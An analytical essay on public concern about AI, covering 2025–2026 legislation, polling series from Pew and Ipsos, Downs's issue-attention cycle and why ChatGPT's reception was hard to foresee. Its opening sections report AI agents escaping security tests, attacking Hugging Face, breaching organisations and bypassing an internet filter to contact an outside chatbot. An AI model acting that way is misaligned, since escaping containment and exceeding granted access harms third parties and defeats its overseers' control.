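Legislators did pass laws that a president cannot cancel by signing an order. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These laws are stronger evidence for Barnett than the executive order is, and they make it hard to claim that public attention produced nothing.

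But they mostly require disclosure and risk management, and a developer that complies can keep training larger models. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, which is close to the "off switch" that MIRI wanted governments to have.

The events of 2026 are a better answer to the pessimist, because companies delayed their own work. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026)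 explains that the company halted some evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company announced a much broader pause. It also shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

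Staff and executives also called for the industry to slow down. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) reported that Altman agreed and made the same promise on evaluators, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

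These events should raise anyone's estimate of *c*, but it is unclear by how much. The pauses followed failures inside the companies, so public opinion may have had little to do with them. They were also voluntary, and the August ones were short. On the other hand, Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, which says that an institution that fails badly will not start acting competently after the next shock, holds up only partly. OpenAI responded to the July incident, but another agent escaped its limits about ten weeks later, and the company then responded more strongly. Thiergart's view looks right so far, since American laboratories made bigger sacrifices in 2026 than the federal government did.

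The pessimist's position is also very hard to disprove if only an indefinite worldwide ban counts as action, because every law or pause short of that becomes more proof that nobody acted. A fair test would have to accept smaller steps, such as a pause that several rivals observe together and that outsiders can verify.

### Whether 2026 supplied an alarm

An event would be a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense if, before anyone had built AGI, it left the heads of the main laboratories and governments unable to say in public, without embarrassment, that action can wait, and if they also agreed on what to do. It would not need to be a disaster, or even strong evidence, since a building's fire alarm is not strong evidence of fire either.

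An unsigned explainer, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people had widely agreed beforehand that this meant general human-level reasoning would soon follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. No such agreement existed, so the scores impressed many people but did not settle whether such reasoning was near. The same had happened with AI's earlier progress in chess, Go and conversation.

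The attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot, and a fairly close match for the example. What followed came nearer to an alarm than anything in 2023. When Amodei, Altman and Musk publicly endorsed slower progress, each knew the others had too, and a rival who wanted to slow down no longer had to fear looking timid. But three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, as ETV Bharat (September 2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. By the end of the month President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI, and neither man seems to have lost face.

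The companies had no agreed policy P either. On 29 September six of them, including Meta, signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Campaigners have asked chief executives for a firmer commitment, to pause if everyone else does too. Such a promise is an attempt to build common knowledge, since each company would stop only if it was sure the others would too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests with hedged demands like this can attract only a limited number of people, while anger at the billionaires who run AI companies is much more widespread.

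Grace's alternative describes these years better than the idea of an alarm does. She expected evidence to accumulate, discussion to escalate and a few people to risk embarrassment by speaking early. She noted that people had taken climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons seriously without any single moment that made it acceptable to worry. A commenter replied that people seldom coordinate effectively before a disaster, citing COVID-19, the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl. The laboratories' pauses fit both views, because concern had been building since 2023 but the companies stopped only after their own agents had broken out.

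## Did public concern rise in 2023, and has it lasted?

Grace expected worry about AI to build up gradually, and Barnett wrote in November 2023 of "popular, growing fears". Opinion polls can test both claims only if a pollster asked similar samples the same question before and after ChatGPT's release. Most pollsters didn't, and many of those first asked about AI in the spring of 2023, so they have no earlier results to show whether concern had risen.

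### The American figures

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan polling organisation. Since 2021 it has asked a panel of American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest round surveyed 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

| Interviews | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
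|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 14 points in under eight months and has stayed within two points of its new level for three years. Most of the people who became more concerned had previously felt equally excited and concerned.

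Only the 2021 round came before ChatGPT, and Pew worded it differently, first explaining that AI programs learn to do things humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The December 2022 round used the current wording but began 12 days after ChatGPT's release. Concern differed by one point between the two rounds, so probably neither the new wording nor ChatGPT's first fortnight had much effect. The rise therefore came between late December 2022 and the end of July 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's growth, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement.

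Someone mildly annoyed by AI-written spam and someone who expects AI to kill everybody can both answer "more concerned than excited", so the question doesn't measure how worried people are. People who already gave that answer could have become more worried since 2023 without changing the results, which have stayed flat.

It does hide a difference between age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by age:

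| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Each group is only a fraction of the sample, so these figures are less certain than the overall one, but the older group's decline continued across three consecutive rounds.

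Young people's growing worry is at least partly about work. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and by 2026, 73% did. Among all adults, the share rose from 64% to 71%. These answers fit the first AI100 panel's expectation that job losses would weigh heavily on people.

Pew finished its 2026 interviews a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its figures don't measure the public's reaction to that summer's incidents and pauses.

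### Other countries and a narrower survey

For *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), the polling company Ipsos interviewed 22,816 adults under 75 in 31 countries between 26 May and 9 June 2023. On average, 52% agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous.

Ipsos printed two figures for the rise since its previous survey, in December 2021: 12 points and 13 points. Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* gives 12 as the average change across the 24 countries in both surveys. The 13 probably comes from comparing the two surveys' overall averages, which cover different sets of countries. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses 13 and dates the starting point to 2022. The actual starting point was almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so some of the rise could have come before the release, though Pew's nearly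 identical results for 2021 and 2022 suggest that little of it did in the United States.

People became more nervous about AI, but over the same period the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose three points, to 54%. The share who expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within five years rose seven points, to 66%.

Since then the Ipsos figure has levelled off, much as Pew's has. It slipped to 50% in 2024 and returned to 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). The averages are rough because each country counts equally, whatever its population. They are also rough because in about half the countries, including India and Brazil, respondents were more urban, better educated or richer than the general population.

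A third series, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, comes from the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation interested in whether people extend moral concern to machines. The institute surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a separate sample of 1,169 between April and June 2023, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that more people in 2023 than in 2021 thought AI might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations.

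The overall change was small, however. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found a statistically significant difference in only nine of 93 comparisons between the two years. At the usual 5% threshold, with no correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce four or five. Most AIMS questions are about the minds and moral standing of robots, and a chatbot's launch need not change people's views on those subjects. Samples of this size can also miss a shift of three or four points. The survey found change in the same direction as Pew did, but it does not show that the public revised its whole view of AI in 2023.

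Support for a ban on developing sentient AI, one of its measures, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, when the institute questioned 1,099 people. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) advise caution in reading trends from their data. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

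Pauketat and her colleagues also ran the 2024 questionnaire on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and only 57% of that sample supported the ban. The nine-point gap between the two samples, which were questioned in the same weeks, is bigger than the whole rise between 2021 and 2024. An apparent trend across polls by different companies may therefore reflect differences between their samples rather than a change in opinion.

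### One-off polls about extinction

Most of the poll figures about extinction quoted in 2023 came from questions that nobody had asked before. In April, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, 61% said AI threatened humanity's future. The 15-point gap probably comes more from the wording than from events between the two polls, because a threat to humanity's future can include harms short of extinction.

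Policy questions also differed in the answers they offered. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. It also cites a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72% preferred slowing development down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Someone who thinks the pace is fine, or has no view, may still choose "slow down" when the main alternative is "speed up".

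Monmouth University in New Jersey asked Americans in 2015 and again in late January 2023 whether they were worried that machines with artificial intelligence could threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%, so most Americans already said they were worried two months before the pause letter. But with eight years between the polls, nobody can tell how much of the 11-point rise followed ChatGPT.

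There is less evidence on whether the fear of extinction has lasted. YouGov repeated its question in June 2025 and got 43%, close to the 2023 figure. Gallup and Bentley University asked about harm in general, and the share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in both 2024 and 2025. Many had moved to the view that it did equal amounts of each. So concern has lasted in the balance of feelings that Pew measures, and probably about extinction, but people's overall judgment of AI became somewhat milder after 2023.

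### Attention

After 2023, attention to AI mostly rose without concern rising too. The best study of press coverage in the first months after ChatGPT's launch is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), which analysed 5,846 articles that mentioned AI on widely read English-language news sites, from six months before the launch to six months after. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, from a level that was already historically high. It also focused more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. The data end in spring 2023, so the study doesn't cover what came next.

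Measures of curiosity about ChatGPT peaked early. Its article was the most-read page on English Wikipedia in 2023, with about 49 million views, but ranked twelfth in 2024, with about 17 million. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell for three months in the summer of 2023, according to Similarweb, and recovered in September. Many observers attributed the dip to school holidays.

Measures of exposure to AI kept rising. In Pew's panel, 26% of adults had heard or read "a lot" about AI in December 2022, 33% in the summer of 2023 and 47% in June 2025. The second increase was twice the first, although concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. This measure tends to rise over time, because people who have heard a lot about something seldom report later that they have heard only a little. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults were using chatbots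 by 2026, roughly a quarter of them every day, and describes the public as deeply sceptical of AI.

Politicians' attention to AI followed a similar course. Stanford's yearly index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 49 countries in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The next edition used a longer list of countries and found a further rise of about 21% in 2024.

These measures bear on Kokotajlo's scenario, in which excitement collapses in 2024. He was right that the novelty would wear off but wrong that interest in the product would fade too, because people look something up in an encyclopaedia before they are familiar with it and afterwards just use it.

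### Where AI ranks among people's worries

Asking people about AI suggests to them that it matters. Measuring salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among a person's priorities, therefore requires a question that doesn't prompt them. Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In 2023 the usual answers were the government, inflation, the economy and immigration, while AI and technology together accounted for about 1% at most. Ipsos runs a monthly survey of what worries people around the world, but respondents choose from a fixed list, which did not include AI in 2023.

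In these polls, 52% of people in the summer of 2023 were more worried than excited about AI, but at most 1% named it as the country's main problem. A legislator could therefore be confident that voters would approve of a law on AI and that few would punish her for not passing one. This helps to explain how President Trump could cancel the executive order without much political trouble.

The 2024 presidential election was a fair test of whether public concern had lasted. In 2023, a participant in the LessWrong discussion about the alignment community's lack of preparation wrote that some candidate would almost certainly seize on AI, and that it might become a central issue. Trump's platform included a promise to revoke the executive order on AI, but the campaign was mainly about prices, immigration, abortion and the candidates themselves.

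Hobbhahn's portrayal of constituents as indifferent to AI looks more realistic on this measure than on concern. In 2023, real constituents said they cared about AI when pollsters asked, but they had more pressing complaints.

AI remained far from the top of Gallup's list of main problems in 2024 and 2025, but its position in late 2026 is much less certain. AI is most likely to become a bigger public concern through the growing fear for jobs among adults under 30, because unemployment and the cost of living have always ranked high and people can link AI to them. A voter who names "jobs" as the main problem may already be thinking of AI, but Gallup would record the answer under jobs.

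### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs offered a general account of why public interest rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He was writing about pollution, and he described five stages:

1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event brings alarmed discovery, along with enthusiasm about solving the problem quickly.
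3. People realise what a solution would cost, in money and in benefits they would have to give up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or afraid to think about it, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets occasional attention, more than it had before the discovery, and the institutions created during the excitement carry on.

The years from 2022 to 2025 match Downs's sequence in several respects. Experts had worried for years before the wider public did. In spring 2023 people were alarmed but also confident that hearings, institutes and a summit could deal with the problem. By 2025 governments were talking about the risk of falling behind China or losing investment. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped the word "safety" from its name that June. Both continued to operate, as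 Downs would expect.

If people had become bored or discouraged, as Downs's account predicts, concern should have drifted back towards its 2022 level, but polls show that it has not. His account does allow for this, since he wrote about the intensity of interest rather than about opinions, and 52% of people can remain uneasy about something they seldom think about. That is roughly what happened between 2023 and 2025.

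His conditions for the cycle explain why it may not finish for AI. He thought it applied to problems that hurt a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting the majority or a powerful few, and that are no longer exciting enough to hold the news. AI has met the second condition, but it meets the first less and less, now that 71% of Americans expect it to reduce the number of jobs. It has hardly met the third, because companies release a more capable system every few months, whereas pollution looked the same from one year to the next.

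Some people in the safety movement feared in 2023 that attention had come too soon. They thought that if dangerous AI took more than ten years to arrive, the public would remember the extinction warnings as a false alarm just when a warning was most needed. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive and harmful things in the meantime, so the warnings would not seem like a false alarm. Three years later the reply looks right, but the fear was about a period of ten years or more.

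### What people objected to in 2023

The phrase "the backlash of 2023" covers several disputes, with different people involved and different aims.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| January | New York City blocks ChatGPT on school devices and networks; Sciences Po, a university in Paris, bans its use | cheating |
| 13 January | three artists sue the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney | copyright, loss of income |
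| 22 March | the pause letter | propaganda, jobs, loss of control |
| 31 March–28 April | ChatGPT is unavailable in Italy | privacy, children's access |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | false information, jobs, AI surpassing people |
| 2 May–27 September | Hollywood writers' strike | pay, jobs, credit for scripts |
| 30 May | the extinction statement | extinction |
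| 14 July–9 November | Hollywood actors' strike | pay, copies of actors' faces and voices |
| September | the Authors Guild and well-known novelists sue OpenAI | copyright |
| 27 December | *The New York Times* sues OpenAI and Microsoft | copyright |

Only one of the ten is about extinction alone. The pause letter and Hinton's warnings combined extinction with nearer dangers. The letter asked whether to let machines flood the news with untruths and automate jobs, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to a public and verifiable one. More than 33,700 people eventually signed, according to Humanist Perspectives, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. False signatures appeared in the first days, including one in the name of China's president, and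 the organisers had to start checking signatures.

Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His immediate worry was that people would soon be unable to tell which pictures, videos and texts were real.

No laboratory paused because of the pause letter, but the other disputes produced more concrete results. Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models, did not check users' ages, and had suffered a breach on 20 March that exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it within a month, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data. The Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios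 from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. New York's schools dropped their ban in May, after four months.

Some of these disputes were responses to generative AI as a whole, or older quarrels to which AI had been added, more than responses to ChatGPT. The artists were fighting image generators released in 2022 before ChatGPT, and in December 2022 artists protested against AI pictures on the portfolio site ArtStation. The largest issue in both Hollywood strikes was pay in the age of streaming, and the strikes would probably have happened without AI.

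### Language models or years of groundwork

Barnett thought the timing showed that language models, rather than a push by effective altruists, had caused the reaction. Others gave the safety movement much more credit. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant rejected the idea that the movement had been unprepared. He argued that 20 years of groundwork had made AI risk a respectable worry, and pointed to the well-known signatories of the extinction statement, sympathetic newspaper articles and British government funding for safety research.

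In a later exchange, another commenter imagined a world where ChatGPT appears but the reaction doesn't follow. People take ChatGPT as proof that AI is helpful and easy to control, respected scientists and executives won't sign a statement about extinction, politicians want to speed AI up, and the British summit is about innovation. The commenter thought this quite plausible and concluded that the actual outcome depended on what particular people did. Part of the scenario came true later, when the Paris summit of 2025 was largely about investment and opportunity.

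The two sides are partly explaining different things: how concerned the public was, what it was concerned about, and what governments did in response.

Barnett has the better case on the amount of concern. Books and open letters about AI risk had been appearing since 2014 or earlier, yet Pew's figures barely changed between 2021 and 2022. If groundwork could raise public concern without a product, it should have done so by then. The European evidence also supports Barnett, since Sciences Po banned ChatGPT in January 2023, before any campaign had begun, and Italy's regulator was enforcing an ordinary privacy law. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there and the rules were mainly about controlling content.

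However, most of the worried people had never used ChatGPT. In a separate Pew survey in July 2023, 18% of American adults had ever tried it. Even if all of them were more concerned than excited, another 34% of adults were concerned and had never used it, about two thirds of everyone who was concerned. They had learned about it from the news or from other people. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the news was increasingly quoting experts and politicians on the dangers. Some of those experts had been preparing what to say for years. So ChatGPT affected the public largely through coverage that the safety movement helped to shape.

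The safety movement has a stronger claim to have influenced what people worried about. For the first two months after ChatGPT's release, people talked mainly about cheating, misinformation and copyright. Extinction became a leading topic only after the pause letter in late March. That timing suggests the letter had an effect, but GPT-4 had come out eight days before the letter's date, and journalists were already uneasy without prompting from campaigners. In February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had published a conversation in which Microsoft's new chatbot declared its love for him. In March he called GPT-4 "exciting and scary" and doubted that anyone knew half of the risks to come, as the World Economic Forum (2023) reported. Its article also cites an Ipsos survey of expectations for 2023 in 34 countries. On average, 27% of people thought it likely that a rogue AI program would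 cause problems around the world that year. The share was much higher in India, Indonesia and China, where the English-speaking safety movement had little presence.

Government action seems to owe most to particular people. In April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth wrote that the race to build "God-like AI" must slow down. Rishi Sunak's government later put him in charge of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Without people like him available, a British summit on AI might well have been about innovation, as the commenter imagined.

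Comparing countries gives only limited evidence about what caused the concern. The six most nervous countries in the 2023 Ipsos survey were Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Ireland, which averaged 64%, against 49% for the other 25. Supporters of the safety movement would predict this, since the movement worked mostly in English. But ChatGPT also worked best in English, and it was American films that popularized the killer robot. Japan was the least nervous country at 23%, although it was one of ChatGPT's larger markets, which is evidence against the idea that exposure to the product is enough to make people afraid. Italy, the one Western country that blocked ChatGPT, was slightly below the average at 50%. These figures are all levels in June 2023, and identifying the cause would require knowing how much each country changed.

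Later events partly support each side. Barnett expected the reaction to recur with each stronger product, but between the summer of 2023 and June 2026 the models improved enormously while Pew's overall figure for concern did not change. Among adults under 30, however, concern rose from 42% to 55% over the same period, despite a dip in 2024. At least some of that concern seems to be about jobs, which the extinction statement did not mention, so a campaign by safety organisations does not explain the rise very well.

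Better evidence would be a weekly poll with the same question from November 2022 to August 2023. It could show whether concern climbed with ChatGPT's audience through January and February or jumped after the open letters of 22 March and 30 May. If the poll had separate questions on jobs, cheating, privacy and extinction, the groundwork account would predict a late jump in concern about extinction alone, while Barnett's would predict that all four concerns rose together. Comparing changes in concern by country with each country's ChatGPT traffic and newspaper coverage of the letters would give a second test.

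Researchers could also run an experiment, randomly assigning people to spend an hour with a chatbot, read the extinction statement, do both or do neither, and comparing their worries before and after. If the statement affected only people who had also used the chatbot, both sides would be right about 2023, because the groundwork would have needed the product to have an effect. An experiment in 2026 could not recreate the surprise, though, because about half of American adults already use chatbots and few can have missed the warnings.

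## Could the size and speed have been foreseen in 2021?

The best argument that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's reception in 2021 is that it surprised OpenAI. The people who built the product and watched testers use it made guesses just before the launch that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, so an outsider who had seen only GPT-3 had little chance a year earlier. But Altman said six weeks after the launch that the step from OpenAI's earlier models to ChatGPT "should have been predictable", and chatbots had already drawn enormous audiences, mostly in China.

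### What OpenAI's staff expected

Before the launch, OpenAI employees guessed in a poll on the office messaging service Slack how many users ChatGPT would get. Most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and colleagues called one suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel gave a slightly different account in The Atlantic in November 2023, after interviewing ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. They wrote, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. There may have been two contests, or one that people remembered differently. More than a million people registered within five days, so the top bet in The Atlantic's account was at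 least ten times too low, and most of the guesses in The Verge's were 20 to 100 times too low.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity". Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said they still didn't understand what was driving that popularity. The day after the launch, Altman wrote that demand was much higher than expected (The Stack, *Could OpenAI's new ChatGPT displace Google?*). In January, at an event run by the venture capital publication StrictlyVC, he said he would have expected about a tenth of the users and a tenth of the hype.

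OpenAI had some evidence for its low expectations. The Verge reports that it had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. It then gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives of staff, and about 10% used it every day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that the testers were unsure what they were supposed to talk to it about. The company switched for a while to building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. Brockman admitted he had doubted ChatGPT would work.

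Other companies' chatbots were also discouraging. Meta made BlenderBot 3 free to Americans in August 2022, and the press mostly covered the rude things it said about Mark Zuckerberg. In November, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days online because it made up research. An employee who based a forecast for ChatGPT on earlier free chatbots from large AI laboratories would reasonably have guessed low.

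The test with friends and relatives was a poor way to predict demand, though. Ten per cent of 50 people is five people, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The test also could not measure how fast users would tell other people. After the launch, Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill up with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations, publicity that a closed test could not produce.

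The staff may also have been unusually bad at judging how the public would react. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. The staff's surprise is therefore good evidence that the size of the reaction was hard to foresee from inside the company, but somewhat weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

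Some insiders had accepted a forecast of much larger numbers. In a discussion begun by the LessWrong user Thane (2025), Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 had thought *What 2026 looks like* "seems about right". That scenario has hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots by 2026. Kokotajlo is remembering praise for his own work, though, and his readers may have been thinking of its technical claims. The staff who placed the bets were also forecasting a single launch, and someone could expect chatbots to have hundreds of millions of users in five years while expecting a research preview to have 50,000 in its first week.

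### Why capability did not give the date

Even a forecaster in 2021 who knew exactly how well OpenAI's models would score on every standard test through the end of 2022 could not have predicted from those scores when the public would react. Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities, as measured by those tests, were not substantially different from its predecessors'. Leike said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

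OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, the other GPT-3.5 model, two days before ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it handled more complex instructions than earlier models and wrote better long texts. Developers welcomed it, but ChatGPT was the one people talked about throughout the following year. Unlike text-davinci-003, ChatGPT had a chat window, was free, and had been trained on conversations. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists who worked on it, told Heaven that this training had "a big positive impact". Nobody can say how much each difference mattered, because OpenAI introduced them all at once.

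A forecaster who expected the public to react as soon as the technology was good enough would therefore have predicted a reaction in early 2022, or perhaps in 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Altman had made much the same mistake. He told the StrictlyVC audience that he believed people wanted to use these models through dialogue, and that OpenAI had kept trying to persuade other companies to build a chatbot on its models. He said the model had been available for about ten months and he had expected somebody to build one, but nobody quite did, so OpenAI built it itself.

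The launch date then depended on a few people's decisions. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company changed its mind in November, after its expert chatbots had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had become popular. Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development, while others feared that competitors would release chatbots first. According to The Verge, Schulman made the decision in mid-November. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, remembered a debate about whether the launch was worth the company's time, since it had few chips to spare and mostly saw itself as making tools for developers and businesses (OODA Loop).

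If OpenAI had waited, a rival might have acted first. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, and Google had LaMDA. One of them would probably have released something similar to ChatGPT in 2023, perhaps to a less dramatic reception, because both companies were more cautious and Google had a reputation to protect.

### Chatbots and image generators before ChatGPT

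The Verge reports that the ChatGPT team saw chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedents. That view was wrong if one counts China, and only partly right elsewhere.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described ELIZA, a chatbot he had written. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. It understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The same year, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. So the idea that very many people would confide in a chatbot dates from the 1960s. But few people could use ELIZA itself, because very few had access to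 a computer, and no count of its users exists.

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, in China in May 2014. Within three days, users had reportedly added it to 1.5 million group chats on the messaging service WeChat. WeChat's owner, Tencent, then blocked it, and Microsoft put it on other services. Microsoft's researchers later wrote that XiaoIce had communicated with more than 660 million users since the launch. That total covers several years and dozens of platforms, and includes anybody who sent a message once. Still, XiaoIce is the best precedent for ChatGPT on both size and speed, and any forecaster could have used it in 2021. Kokotajlo added a reference to it when he later edited his scenario.

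Microsoft's attempt to repeat this in English probably did more to shape Western expectations. The company released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages.

Replika, an American app that offers an AI friend, opened to the public in 2017. By 2022 it had around ten million registered users but only about a million active ones, according to the company. Some paid for a subscription, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that people would pay for chatbots because they are fun. Replika had taken five years to reach that size, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected slow growth and a niche audience.

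In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told The Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient. Google suspended him and later dismissed him. The story went around the world, but nobody outside Google could talk to LaMDA at the time, so readers had to decide whether to believe a stranger. The interviewer at the StrictlyVC event said that Lemoine had sounded to her like "a crackpot" until she saw ChatGPT. Her remark suggests that the dispute did not lead to a wider public reaction because people could not try LaMDA themselves.

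The image generators of 2022 let people try generative AI for themselves. In July, OpenAI began inviting many more people from its waiting list to use DALL-E 2. When it dropped the list at the end of September, it reported more than 1.5 million active users, who made over two million images a day. In October, two months after releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI claimed more than ten million daily users. That count included people using the model through other companies' apps, and nobody checked it independently.

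| System | When | Users | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 1966 | unknown | people with access to a suitable computer |
| XiaoIce | 2014 to about 2018 | over 660 million | everyone who had ever exchanged messages with it |
| Replika | 2022 | about 10 million | registered accounts |
| Replika | 2022 | about 1 million | active users |
| LaMDA | June 2022 | none outside Google | |
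| DALL-E 2 | September 2022 | over 1.5 million | active users, by invitation |
| Stable Diffusion | October 2022 | over 10 million | daily users of all apps, company claim |

Someone writing in August 2021 could have known about LaMDA, which Google had announced that May, but not about the dispute over it or the two image generators. The image generators matter more for judging OpenAI's staff, who placed their bets two months after the company had reported that 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2. Given that figure, a guess of a million users in ChatGPT's first week was high but not far-fetched.

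### The arithmetic of growth

Kokotajlo's August 2021 note gives figures for a simple projection. It reports 10 million active chatbot users in China, in a market worth $420 million a year, and a world market of about $2 billion, which one article expected to grow by around 30% a year.

If the number of users grows by 30% a year from 10 million in 2021, it reaches only 37 million in 2026 and 100 million in about 2030 (ln 10 / ln 1.3 ≈ 8.8 years). Reaching "hundreds of millions" in 2026 requires much faster growth. For 300 million, the number of users must multiply by 30 in five years, which is growth of about 97% a year (30^(1/5) ≈ 1.97).

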